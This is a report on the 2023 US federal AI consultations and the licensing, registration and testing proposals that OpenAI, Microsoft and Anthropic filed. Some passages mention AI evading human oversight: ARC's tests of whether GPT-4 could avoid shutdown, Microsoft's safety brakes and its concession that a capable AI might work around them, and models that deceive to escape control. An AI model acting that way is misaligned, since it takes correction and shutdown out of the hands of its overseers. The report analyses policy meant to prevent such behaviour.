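# What AI companies told the US government about catastrophic risk in 2023

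## The three consultations and what they asked

In 2023, three US federal bodies asked the public how the government should deal with artificial intelligence. In April, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked how to hold AI developers accountable. In May, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked what the national priorities for AI should be. In December, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for help with the duties President Biden had given it in an executive order. Together they received about 2,200 responses, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which were building some of the most capable AI systems.

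Those answers are an early public record of what the four companies wanted from government and how openly they wrote about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is its most extreme form. A filing is a company's written answer to one of these requests. "The 2023 filings" includes the companies' answers to NIST's December request, which they submitted on February 2, 2024.

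### How a request for comment works

An agency that wants outside views publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with questions and a deadline. NTIA called its notice a request for comment and the other two called theirs requests for information, but the procedure is much the same. Anyone may answer, and NIST's respondents included Greenpeace USA, a nurses' union, a group of 20 states and 13 anonymous individuals.

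None of the three agencies proposed a rule in these notices. They were asking for feedback before any proposal existed, a practice described in Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*. When an agency does propose a rule, it has a legal duty to consider the relevant comments before it finalizes it. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* cites that duty as a reason to think that officials take in what AI companies send them, but the duty didn't apply to these three notices.

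Responses to the consultations were not binding. OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that responses "are not offers" and could not become a contract. A company could ask for strict rules in June and lobby against them in the autumn without breaking any promise. All three agencies also let respondents choose which topics to address.

The answers were public as well. NIST refused comments from anyone who wanted part of the text kept confidential, and the other two agencies told respondents to leave out proprietary information. So the filings show what each company was willing to tell its competitors, customers and critics, which may differ a good deal from what its staff believed. OSTP limited responses to 10 pages and NIST to 25.

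### The companies and the terms

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google, the search and cloud company, builds its models largely through its lab Google DeepMind. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing. By 2023 it was also OpenAI's largest investor and was putting OpenAI's models into its own products.

All four worked on highly capable foundation models, also called frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced level of their time. Much of the argument in the filings is about two kinds of rule for these models, licensing and registration. Under licensing, a developer needs permission from the government, which can refuse it, before building or releasing certain models. Registration is a much weaker requirement in practice, because the developer only has to tell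 the government about a model or a training run and can then carry on without waiting for an answer.

The other recurring subject is testing. In red teaming, people or programs attack or probe a model to find harmful behavior. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help make a weapon, deceive people or copy itself. A red team may run such an evaluation, but red teams also look for much milder faults, like insults or invented facts.

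### The setting

The consultations ran alongside an unusually busy year in AI policy:

- **March 14, 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on public offer.
- **May 4:** The White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), announced that leading developers, including all four companies, had committed to public assessments of their existing systems.
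- **May 16:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee and spoke in favor of licensing the most powerful models.
- **May 25:** Microsoft published a blueprint for AI rules. Its president, Brad Smith, presented it as a response to the company's meeting with White House officials earlier that month, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.
- **May 30:** The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
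- **July 21:** President Biden presented voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, the four among them.
- **October 30:** Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among much else, made developers report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

The July commitments were promises to the White House, not backed by any new law. Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of its product teams would red-team high-risk systems before release, and that it would share summaries of the testing with "key stakeholders as appropriate". Other commitments were vaguer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which studies whether the companies kept their commitments, quotes several that begin "Companies commit generally to", including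 the one on safety research.

The order of these events affects what can be inferred from each filing. The NTIA deadline fell 13 days after the extinction statement and almost four weeks after Altman's testimony. By then, the chief executive or the head of the main AI laboratory at three of the four companies had said publicly that AI might end humanity, so a taboo on the subject can't explain a mild filing in June. When companies filed with NIST in February 2024, a reporting requirement for the largest models already existed, so they had less reason to ask for one.

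### NTIA: accountability

NTIA is the part of the Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It has no general power to regulate AI companies. It published its request on April 13, 2023, and took comments until June 12 for a report on accountability policy, which it issued in March 2024. It received roughly 1,447 comments (NTIA, 2023).

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) used "accountability" to mean ways of showing outsiders that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe, with the financial audit as its model. In the document, an "assessment" is usually a developer's own review of its system, and an "audit" is usually an external check against accepted benchmarks. NTIA listed policies that others had suggested, such as mandatory audits, certificates for auditors and bounties for finding faults, and asked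 specifically for views on them, but the list did not include licensing of developers.

Most of the 34 questions that followed have little to do with catastrophic risk. NTIA listed bias, effectiveness, privacy and transparency as what auditors commonly look for, and added misinformation and deepfakes for language models and social media. Its examples of existing rules included a New York City law on bias in hiring software and Federal Reserve guidance on banks' models.

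A few questions did leave room for more. In question 1, NTIA asked whether accountability could work "in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds", which gave respondents a clear opening to call for binding limits on dangerous models. Question 17 was about fitting accountability measures to the level of risk and who should calculate that risk. In question 18, NTIA raised the idea of releasing higher-risk systems with quality certificates. Question 26 was the most direct: "Is the lack of a federal law focused on AI systems a barrier" to accountability? Question 30 covered what such a law should contain, which agency should enforce it, and whether the rules should be "sectoral or horizontal", meaning separate for each industry or common to all.

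The agency asked very little about severe harm. Question 4 was about "systemic and/or collective risks", and its examples included workplace safety, the democratic process, and "human autonomy, or emergent risks". The phrase "emergent risks" was the closest the agency came to mentioning severe harm. None of the 34 questions contains the words "licensing", "registration" or "catastrophe".

This makes the NTIA filings the most informative of the three sets, because a company that wrote about licensing or weapons in June 2023 had raised the subject itself. OpenAI and Microsoft both raised licensing, and Anthropic proposed that developers report large training runs in advance, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) opens with the complaint that no robust process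 existed for evaluating present systems or the "more capable systems of the future".

A company's silence about catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. A company that never mentioned it had still answered the questions it was asked. But the narrow questions are at best a partial excuse, because NTIA also told commenters that its list was not exhaustive and that they were welcome to address relevant questions it had left out.

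### OSTP: national priorities

OSTP, the White House office that advises the president on science and technology, issued its request on May 23, 2023. The Federal Register published it three days later, and comments closed on July 7. Its stated purpose was to help develop a National AI Strategy. The trade publication MeriTalk reported 491 comments.

The 29 questions range from greenhouse gases to civic engagement and jobs, and the first group concerns rights, safety and national security. In question 3, OSTP asked whether any "voluntary or mandatory oversight" would reduce risk, and whether the government could learn from other sectors that use "registration, incentives, certification, or licensing". This was the only one of the three consultations in which an agency asked the public about licensing and registration by name. Question 7 was about the national security risks of AI and how to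 reduce them. Respondents could have raised engineered diseases or cyberattacks there, or under question 29, which was open to any other topic.

The replies varied as widely as the questions. TechTarget's *White House receives feedback on national AI priorities* describes proposals ranging from creating a central oversight agency to leaving the work to businesses. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wanted "powerful and unprecedented frontier AI models" to undergo a risk assessment before deployment, which would be compulsory for models with federal funding. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of the technology but not for the technology itself.

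Google responded to OSTP, but it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. All three had sent comments to NTIA a few weeks earlier, and OSTP told respondents that it would draw on the comments NTIA had already received. Their absence would therefore mean less than it seems to, since they could reasonably have decided not to write again, especially with a ten-page limit.

### NIST: testing and standards

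NIST, like NTIA, belongs to the Department of Commerce. It develops measurements, standards and technical guidelines, most of which companies adopt by choice. In January 2023 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Executive Order 14110 gave it more work, including writing guidelines for red teaming. NIST (2023) published its request on December 21, 2023, and took comments until February 2, 2024. Its public list of replies has 242 entries.

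The agency listed topics instead of numbered questions, under three of its assignments: guidelines for AI safety and security, ways of labeling and detecting AI-generated content, and international standards. Licensing was not among the topics because the agency wanted to know how to test models, and permission to build them was outside its assignments.

NIST did, however, ask about severe harm explicitly. The risks it wanted to learn to measure included "Exacerbating chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) risks" and helping malicious hackers. On red teaming, it asked for current best practices for identifying "harmful or dangerous capabilities". It also asked what red teaming misses, what other methods could fill the gaps, and how to share a model with outside testers while protecting the developer's intellectual property.

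NIST's list leaves out loss of human control. Biden's order defined the models of most concern, which it called dual-use foundation models, and gave three examples of serious risk: weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. NIST named the first two. The closest it came to the third was a line on AI systems that can control physical equipment, so a company that wanted to discuss loss of control had to raise it unprompted.

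Responses to NIST should therefore be read in the opposite way from responses to NTIA. A company that mentioned biological weapons in February 2024 was answering a direct request, so the mention alone is weak evidence of its candor. Details about which tests it ran, what results would have worried it, and what it would then have done are better evidence. NIST had asked for this kind of detail, saying it was more interested in "specific and actionable" information than in general statements.

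### Who answered

All four companies wrote to NTIA. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, gives the docket numbers for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Dinesh gives Microsoft's. All four also wrote to NIST, which dates all their filings February 2, 2024, the deadline. Microsoft's letter (2024) has the same date.

The record of company responses to OSTP is incomplete. MeriTalk reported on Google's filing, which dealt mostly with the federal AI workforce. Wei and colleagues list no OSTP filing from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but they spent only nine person-hours on their search and missed Google's, so their list doesn't establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed. OSTP was the only agency that asked about licensing by name, and there is no confirmed response to it from either of the two companies that had just endorsed licensing.

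| Company | NTIA, June 2023 | OSTP, July 2023 | NIST, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (NTIA-2023-0005-1245) | Not confirmed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes (NTIA-2023-0005-0640) | Not confirmed | Yes |
| Google | Yes (NTIA-2023-0005-1308) | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes (NTIA-2023-0005-1337) | Not confirmed | Yes |

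## OpenAI's and Microsoft's support for licensing

OpenAI and Microsoft both supported licensing in their 2023 answers to NTIA, unlike many other companies. Imbue, an AI company that analyzed the submissions, found that a surprising number of respondents, particularly corporations, assumed the government's main role would be to support their own best practices.

OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted to require licenses only for frontier models, and both saw the data centers that supply the computing power as a way to enforce this. Microsoft's proposal was much more detailed, with most of the detail in a policy paper it published 18 days before the NTIA deadline.

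### What OpenAI told NTIA

OpenAI's comment is six pages long, while Microsoft's is 16 and Google's is 33, according to Torres in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*. Licensing comes at the very end of OpenAI's comment.

In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI agreed that some rules should apply to AI across all industries and others only in fields such as medicine or employment. It supported voluntary commitments on testing before new laws arrived. Two of its other remarks bear on licensing. OpenAI said its models needed "a unique scale of computing resources", which it called a promising basis for extra duties on companies like itself. It also wanted any new rules for highly capable models to leave everyone able to "fairly compete and innovate".

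Most of what follows describes things OpenAI was already doing:

- It published a "system card" with each major release, and had written two by then, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. A system card covers the model and also the filters and usage rules around it, because those affect how much harm the model can do.
- It had its own staff and outside experts red-team new models during development. OpenAI picked the outsiders, mostly academics and industry professionals, and evaluated their findings itself.
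- It ran automated tests of how readily a model produced unwanted content, and used the scores to help decide which version to release. Its examples were erotic content, hateful content and content about self-harm.
- It banned harmful uses, trained its models to refuse some requests, and had software and human reviewers look for violations. Repeat offenders could get a warning, a suspension or a ban.

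OpenAI chose the testers, judged the results and decided what to publish, and it did not say in its comment what test result would have stopped a release. The automated tests it described also have little to do with the argument for licensing. A model that never writes anything obscene might still be very good at breaking into computers, and the argument depends on what a model can do on its own or in the hands of an attacker.

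OpenAI discussed that problem under the heading "Open Challenges in AI Accountability". It wrote that as models' capabilities grow, "so do the scale and severity of the risks they may pose", particularly if a malicious person directs the model or if the model "is not properly aligned with human values". It was building dangerous capability evaluations, some of them simple and automated and others long exercises by human experts, but it didn't name any dangerous capabilities. Microsoft was more specific about OpenAI's own model. It reported in its policy paper that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested whether GPT-4 could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. OpenAI only referred readers to the GPT-4 system card, which covers ARC's work.

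OpenAI was also cautious about letting outsiders assess its models. It wrote that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable", but that they would require finding assessors with the right expertise and incentives, settling what standard to hold a model to, and allowing for systems that keep changing. These difficulties are real, but OpenAI made no commitment in the meantime and wrote only that it was "monitoring and considering" its own approach.

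### How OpenAI's license would work

OpenAI supported registration and licensing for "future generations" of the most highly capable models because it said they might pose "significant risks to public safety". The system would not have covered GPT-4 or anything else then on the market.

A developer's path would look roughly like this:

1. The developer plans a training run that it expects to produce a highly capable model, and tells the government. OpenAI thought this would let policymakers see where the technology was heading in time to design good rules. It also wanted strong protection for the information disclosed.
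2. If the model is likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe", the developer must get a license to create it.
3. The license holder adopts state-of-the-art security, assesses the model's risks before deployment and adds safeguards. OpenAI thought many of the practices NTIA was considering could become license conditions too, which leaves room for outside audits.
4. The government may also license computing providers, giving it another way to catch a developer who trains without permission.

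The threshold in step 2 would rise each time regulators accepted a more capable model as safe. If they accepted GPT-4, for example, a rival could build an equally capable model without a license, while OpenAI would need one for a stronger successor. The burden would fall mostly on the companies building the most capable models, which makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has seen before.

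The licensing requirement would be hard to apply, though. The developer has to predict how capable a model will be before training it, and Microsoft admitted in its policy paper that larger models had shown abilities that it and others hadn't predicted. Someone also has to decide what counts as "shown to be safe", and a license can't be much more reliable than the tests behind that decision. OpenAI had just explained that the tests for dangerous capabilities were still being developed and that the standards for outside assessors hadn't been settled.

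The proposed conditions had a smaller gap. OpenAI wanted to require a license to create a model, but a risk assessment only before deploying it. Under the proposal as worded, a company that kept a powerful model for internal use would have needed a license and good security, but might never have had to assess the model's risks.

OpenAI defended the idea by noting that licenses are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The US government licenses these industries at different stages. A chemist can create a new molecule without the Food and Drug Administration's permission, but the agency steps in before anyone tests it on people and again before anyone sells it. A nuclear plant needs permission before construction starts, which is the closest match to a license "to create" a model. According to Communications Daily (2024), OpenAI's head of policy planning later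 argued that foundation models need a framework similar to those for nuclear reactors and home energy appliances. Those examples cover a wide range of regulation, since the rules for a reactor are vastly stricter than those for a water heater.

The comparison shows that licensing is an ordinary way to handle dangerous technology, but it is weaker evidence that a regulator could have licensed AI in 2023. Drug regulators can ask for clinical trials and bank regulators can check a bank's capital, but an AI regulator would have had no accepted test of comparable quality.

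OpenAI ended by acknowledging "many open questions" about design without listing them. It didn't name an agency, set a compute threshold, limit how long a decision could take, or propose a penalty for training without a license. It firmly supported the general idea, but described almost every specific measure as something the government "could" do.

### What Microsoft told NTIA

Microsoft made six recommendations to NTIA, which Search Engine Journal lists as building on NIST's risk framework, regulating AI according to its technical layers, improving transparency, training lawmakers and regulators, funding research, and developing international standards. The recommendation on technical layers included licensing for both foundation models and infrastructure providers. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's report on the consultation, cites page 7 of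 Microsoft's comment for the same proposal. It cites the May 25 policy paper for the new agency that would issue the licenses.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divided the AI industry into layers and proposed different rules for each. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's lending software. Microsoft wanted existing law to govern these, so a bank that may not discriminate by race when it approves mortgages may not do so with AI either. Below the applications are the models, and below the models are the data centers that train and run them. Microsoft wanted new laws and licenses for the most capable models and their data centers.

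Microsoft gave a blunter reason for going beyond voluntary measures than anything in OpenAI's comment. It wrote that leading US developers had set themselves high safety standards, but that society shouldn't rely on "good judgment and self-restraint alone". It warned that some people would use AI as a weapon and others would underestimate the dangers. Microsoft endorsed the licensing system that Sam Altman had called for in the Senate the week before, and supported a new regulator to run it.

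#### Licenses for models

The regulator would first have to decide which models need a license. Microsoft suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training, because officials can measure it. It also explained that this wouldn't work for long, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, and a dangerous model could fall below the limit. So it wanted the government to move "in short order" to a threshold based on what models can do. That would be a better rule, but it depends on the same immature tests as OpenAI's proposal.

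To get a license, a developer would give advance notice of large training runs, assess the model for "dangerous or breakthrough capabilities", and have internal and external experts test it extensively before release. The process would include several checkpoints. The assessed risk would determine how the developer could release the model, and monitoring after release would make sure that the safeguards worked and that people stayed in control.

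Microsoft also wanted the licensing system to support cooperation between countries, because it was "currently trivial to move model weights across borders". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

#### Licenses for data centers

Frontier models need very large computing facilities. Microsoft gave the example of a supercomputer in Iowa that it had built exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips. Such facilities are few and hard to hide, so Microsoft called them "an effective control point". To get a license, an operator would have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls.

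The operator would then have ongoing duties to protect the models from attack, share information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and help enforce export controls. Microsoft also raised the possibility that operators would report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run, so the regulator could check whether the customer had a license.

Microsoft proposed three requirements for AI based on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which make banks verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. The developer of a powerful model would have to "know the cloud", meaning that it could use only a licensed data center. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with the customer would have to know who that customer is. Labels on AI-generated video, audio and other material would let the public "know the content". The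 labels mainly protect against fraud and deepfakes and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

One weakness of the banking model is that money-laundering rules work best when the bank has no stake in the customer's business. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran the machines that trained its models. If OpenAI had started an unlicensed training run, Microsoft would have had to report it, even though doing so could have hurt its own investment. Microsoft didn't address this conflict in the paper.

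#### Safety brakes

Microsoft's other major proposal was to require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. The government would identify the high-risk systems, focusing on those that affect large networks, act in the physical world, work with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to build in a way to disengage or shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways, and operators would have to test it regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centers, where the data center operator could step in if the built-in brake failed.

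Microsoft acknowledged that an AI more capable than people might work around the brake, but cited tests in which ARC had found that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude weren't capable of evading human oversight. Those tests show very little about future models, as Microsoft partly conceded when it called for continued testing. They aren't conclusive even for GPT-4, because ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) and didn't have the final version, as OpenAI had disclosed in the system card. In its own comment to NTIA, which Goodman quotes, ARC argued that a thorough evaluation has to include access to fine-tuning.

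Microsoft also wanted it to be "provable" that humans could stay in control of these systems at all times. Nobody knew how to prove this for a large language model, though engineers can come close for an elevator because they understand how it can fail. A regulator who took "provable" literally would therefore have had to keep large language models out of the power grid.

### Where the proposals differ

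| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Not specified | A new agency |
| Models that need a license | Those likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe | Those above a compute threshold, later replaced by a capability threshold |
| Before training | Disclosure or registration, and a license to create the model | Advance notice of large runs, and a license to develop the model |
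| Before release | Risk assessment and safeguards | Risk assessment, internal and external testing, and a license to deploy |
| After release | No specific duties | Continued monitoring, with human control |
| Data centers | Licensing as a possible extra tool | Licensing with continuing duties |
| Critical infrastructure | No separate proposal | Safety brakes and licensed data centers |

In practice, the two proposals differ most in what happens after a developer gets its license. OpenAI's would give the government its main influence before training starts, while Microsoft's would keep the regulator involved through testing, release and use, with the data center as a second check. Microsoft also made testing by outside experts part of the license, while OpenAI still considered it an open question who should assess its models.

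OpenAI and Microsoft both wrote about keeping records of AI systems. OpenAI wanted developers to disclose training runs to the government, with close attention to secrecy. Microsoft wanted a public national registry of high-risk AI systems already in use, which might be useful to someone turned down for a loan. An official worried about the next frontier model would find OpenAI's disclosures more useful than the registry, but could get similar information from the advance notice of training runs in Microsoft's plan.

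Microsoft continued to argue for licensing through 2023. In July it included support for "a licensing regime" among the voluntary commitments it published alongside the White House announcement (Microsoft, 2023). In September its president told a Senate subcommittee that federal law should require safety brakes and "know your customer" duties (Smith, 2023). He also noted that many of Microsoft's principles appeared in the framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who wanted an independent body to license advanced models. When the UK government asked AI companies for their safety policies that year, Microsoft supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for frontier models.

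Searches turned up no OSTP filing from OpenAI or Microsoft, so neither is known to have answered OSTP's direct question about licensing. The closest available evidence is a filing by BSA, a software trade group to which Microsoft belongs. BSA quoted the licensing question and began its answer by proposing a law that would instead require companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI systems. Trade groups tend to take positions that all their members can accept, so the filing is weak evidence of Microsoft's own view, but it suggests that the software industry as a whole wasn't campaigning for licenses.

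### The case against licensing

#### Protection for large companies

Critics of licensing often argue that it would protect the companies asking for it, because a large company can afford lawyers, auditors and a long wait for approval, while a new competitor may not be able to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, made a version of this argument in March 2025, writing that "we shouldn't entrench the biggest companies and gatekeepers with AI licensing schemes". The phrase could refer to government permits or to copyright licenses for training data, but the economic point is similar because a fixed cost is harder for a small company to bear.

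In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft said the licensing rules they supported would be narrow. OpenAI's proposed rules would apply only to models that go beyond what regulators already accept as safe. Microsoft wrote that it didn't want to regulate the "rich ecosystem" of existing models, and that developers could choose among several licensed data centers or build their own.

This answer holds for most small companies. Torres reports that Splyt, a small business that uses AI, told NTIA that heavy regulation could slow startups down, but a company like Splyt would never have needed a frontier license. The companies that would have needed one were already spending enormous sums on computing, so the cost of applying was unlikely to keep a rival out.

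The answer becomes less convincing over time because computing power gets cheaper. A fixed compute threshold would gradually cover smaller developers, and raising it would be harder than setting it. OpenAI's moving threshold avoids this problem only if the regulator keeps certifying new models as safe.

Microsoft also offered to help governments define the threshold, draft the license requirements and enforce them. A new agency would have needed that help, because a few companies had most of the expertise. But regulatory capture tends to happen this way, as an agency that depends on an industry for information gradually comes to see things its way. Microsoft did want agencies in general to have more money and expertise, but neither company proposed any protection against capture, such as a budget for independent technical staff at the licensing agency or a ban on officials leaving to work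 for license holders. Whatever the companies intended, the critics were right that the proposals as written left the agency open to capture.

#### Delay

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to requiring approval in advance. Adam Thierer wrote its NTIA comment, *Comments of the R Street Institute*. According to its *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, the group complained that regulators focus on worst cases and treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent". It argued that a costly certification process would then delay or deny people better health care, safer transport and other benefits. As the title suggests, Google also opposed a single AI regulator.

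R Street was right that any license puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and OpenAI accepted this when it wrote of models "shown to be safe". But R Street was objecting to the certification of AI tools in general, and most of the benefits it listed come from applications. Under Microsoft's plan, a hospital's diagnostic software would not need a frontier license. It could still be delayed if it depended on a new model awaiting approval, as could every other product built on that model.

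A six-month review is worthwhile if a new model might help someone start a pandemic, but not if the worst it can do is make mistakes that its developer can fix the next week. OpenAI and Microsoft needed to show that frontier models could plausibly cause harm as serious as a pandemic, but in these documents they mostly asserted it. They could also have proposed a deadline for each of the regulator's decisions, to limit the delay if they were wrong about the danger, but neither did.

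In March 2024, the R Street Institute argued in a later NTIA consultation that burdensome rules could weaken US security and end the country's lead in advanced computing. Microsoft favored coordination between countries, and its plan to have data centers help enforce export controls would have made it harder for foreign developers to use American hardware. But the global licensing system it wanted didn't exist, and a US license alone couldn't have stopped a developer in another country. R Street's objection is strongest against strict national licensing that other countries don't adopt.

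#### Open models

A developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Microsoft's license conditions would be nearly impossible to meet for such a model, because the developer can't monitor it on other people's computers, check who is using it, or confine it to licensed data centers. The conditions would have come close to banning open models above Microsoft's threshold, though Microsoft didn't call for a ban. OpenAI's comment didn't mention open models. Its conditions were vague enough that a regulator might have approved some open models, though it is hard to see which "deployment safeguards" would still work once users could retrain the model.

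Such a rule would have hurt competitors more than it hurt OpenAI and Microsoft. Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) reports that those two companies, whose systems were largely closed, had driven much of the AI debate in Washington, while Meta and Google promoted more open systems.

The companies again defended licensing by saying that open models below the threshold would remain exempt. Microsoft added that many experts considered secrecy about weights essential to security in some cases. The argument for secrecy is sound, because a company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't fix or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This justifies extra caution with models that have shown a dangerous capability, but not restricting a model just because its training used a lot of computing power, as Microsoft's temporary threshold would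 have done.

### What NTIA did with the proposals

NTIA didn't adopt frontier licensing as one of its eight main recommendations in March 2024. Goodman instead recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed, and suggested registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. Some models and systems would have to be evaluated or certified before release. Requiring a certificate before release is much like requiring a license to deploy. The main difference from OpenAI's proposal is that developers wouldn't need permission to train a model.

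The report also shows that OpenAI's comment was open to different interpretations. In one footnote, Goodman cites it as support for closer scrutiny of highly capable models. In another, she lists OpenAI with the respondents who thought voluntary commitments to audits and other evaluations would be enough. The second reading goes further than the comment supports, because OpenAI had offered voluntary commitments as a step to take while new laws were being developed. But OpenAI had said it was ready to make those commitments, and had described its proposed license only as something the government could consider.

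## Anthropic's proposals for registration, testing and halting release

In its June 2023 comment to NTIA, Anthropic proposed that developers tell the government about large training runs before starting them and let outsiders red-team a model before releasing it. It did not ask for licensing, and developers wouldn't need permission to train a model, but they would have to hold it back if it proved too dangerous.

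The comment is 21 pages long and answers 11 of NTIA's questions. Anthropic offered the comment's opening summary as a reply to three more, including the one about what a federal AI law should contain. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a post from the same week, has nearly the same summary in slightly softer words. Its recommendation on training runs, for example, starts with "Establish" instead of "Require".

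No 2023 OSTP filing from Anthropic turned up in searches, so the NTIA comment is the best evidence of what the company wanted that year. The only OSTP filing that turned up, Anthropic (2025), responds to a later request from the Trump administration.

### What developers would have to tell the government

Anthropic wanted a law "in the near-term" that would require companies to disclose how they evaluate their models and what they find. The law would let companies withhold details from the public if publishing them would expose trade secrets or confidential information. Anthropic had yet to take on part of this duty itself, since it only promised to publish model cards (short documents on a model's performance and safety) with its future releases.

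The registry would cover training runs that hadn't started yet. Before a large run, the developer would give its home country's government details such as:

- the size and type of the model, and the total computing power
- the date when it expected to finish
- its safety plan and risk assessment
- its procedures for monitoring the run and halting it
- the names of the team members responsible

An official could use the first two items to estimate how capable the model might be and when it would arrive, and the safety plan to see whether the developer had thought about what could go wrong. Anthropic said it wanted this information early because new abilities tend to appear in new and larger models, and the risks might rise to "the level of national security concerns".

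Anthropic asked for the registry to have legal protection against public disclosure and the highest available security, because a database of every frontier training run would be very attractive to foreign spies and competitors.

A dishonest developer could evade a registry by not registering. Anthropic suggested that the government "could also explore" a second registry, which would track who buys and uses the most advanced AI chips. A large training run would be hard to hide from officials who had that information. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 managed in practice, would need about 2.9 million days to do 10^26 operations, so a developer would need about 29,000 such chips to finish in 100 days.

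The same list of possible measures included safety checks on large new runs, on-site or remote monitoring, penalties for developers that broke the rules, and tracking exports of the weights of models above some level of capability. Together these would be much stricter than the registry alone. But Anthropic presented them only as ideas to explore, and left the chip registry out of its summary.

### Outside testing and the rule for halting release

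Anthropic wanted the law to require outside red teaming before an advanced AI system could be released. The testing would be done by a central body such as NIST, or by independent researchers through an API, which lets them use the model without having a copy. This went further than OpenAI, which had left outside assessment as an open question.

Anthropic pointed out that almost everyone who was good at red teaming language models worked for the companies that built them. It therefore asked the government to help establish good outside testers before making such testing compulsory. It didn't suggest a date, so an official could have agreed with the proposal and still waited years to require anything.

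The rule for halting release also depended on future research. The government would first fund better safety tests and use them to set a risk threshold. It could then require developers to test all models against the threshold. A model below the threshold could go on sale once someone had verified that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators, who would review the model immediately. The model would stay off the market until "appropriate safeguards" had been settled. A model above the threshold with good enough safeguards could presumably be released, though Anthropic didn't discuss that case.

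It's also unclear who would make the decision. Anthropic wrote that someone should notify the regulators, which suggests that the developer would stop first and the government would step in afterwards. But it also wrote about determining safeguards "before allowing deployment", which suggests that the developer would then need permission to deploy. The difference matters most when a developer thinks its safeguards are good enough and the regulator doesn't. Under the first reading, the developer might never report the model.

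Anthropic returned to the idea in October 2026 with a draft bill for Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That is more concrete than the 2023 proposal, but "imminently" is a hard condition to meet. A test might show that a model can help someone build a weapon without showing that anyone is about to do it. Under the 2023 proposal, that result could have been enough to halt the release. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), AI safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

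### How registration differs from a license

If a developer proposed a very large training run with a poor safety plan, a regulator could forbid the run under the licensing systems that OpenAI and Microsoft supported. Under Anthropic's proposal, officials would read the plan and might object to it, but the developer could still go ahead. The government would get its first clear chance to stop the developer when it wanted to release the model.

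Under this approach, nobody has to predict how capable a model will be before it exists, which was a serious problem with OpenAI's license. Developers also don't have to wait for approval, and there is less to gain from capturing an agency that can't refuse applications.

Registration does little about dangers that arise before release. Someone could steal the model's weights, or the developer could use a dangerous model internally for months. Anthropic partly addressed this by asking for reviews during training, directly after it, and before deployment. A company with a powerful internal model could therefore have faced more testing under Anthropic's plan than under OpenAI's license, even though OpenAI's plan sounds stricter.

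Wei and colleagues put OpenAI and Anthropic in the same row of their comparison, for companies that supported "licensing and/or registration requirements". They also noted that Anthropic's registry might need new legislation. The row is accurate, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the two companies wanted the same thing.

The distinction would also have been smaller if the government had adopted Anthropic's more tentative ideas. "Safety verification" of a large new training run would work much like a license if the developer had to pass it before starting the run. Anthropic didn't explain what would happen to a developer that failed.

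### Tests for deception and autonomy

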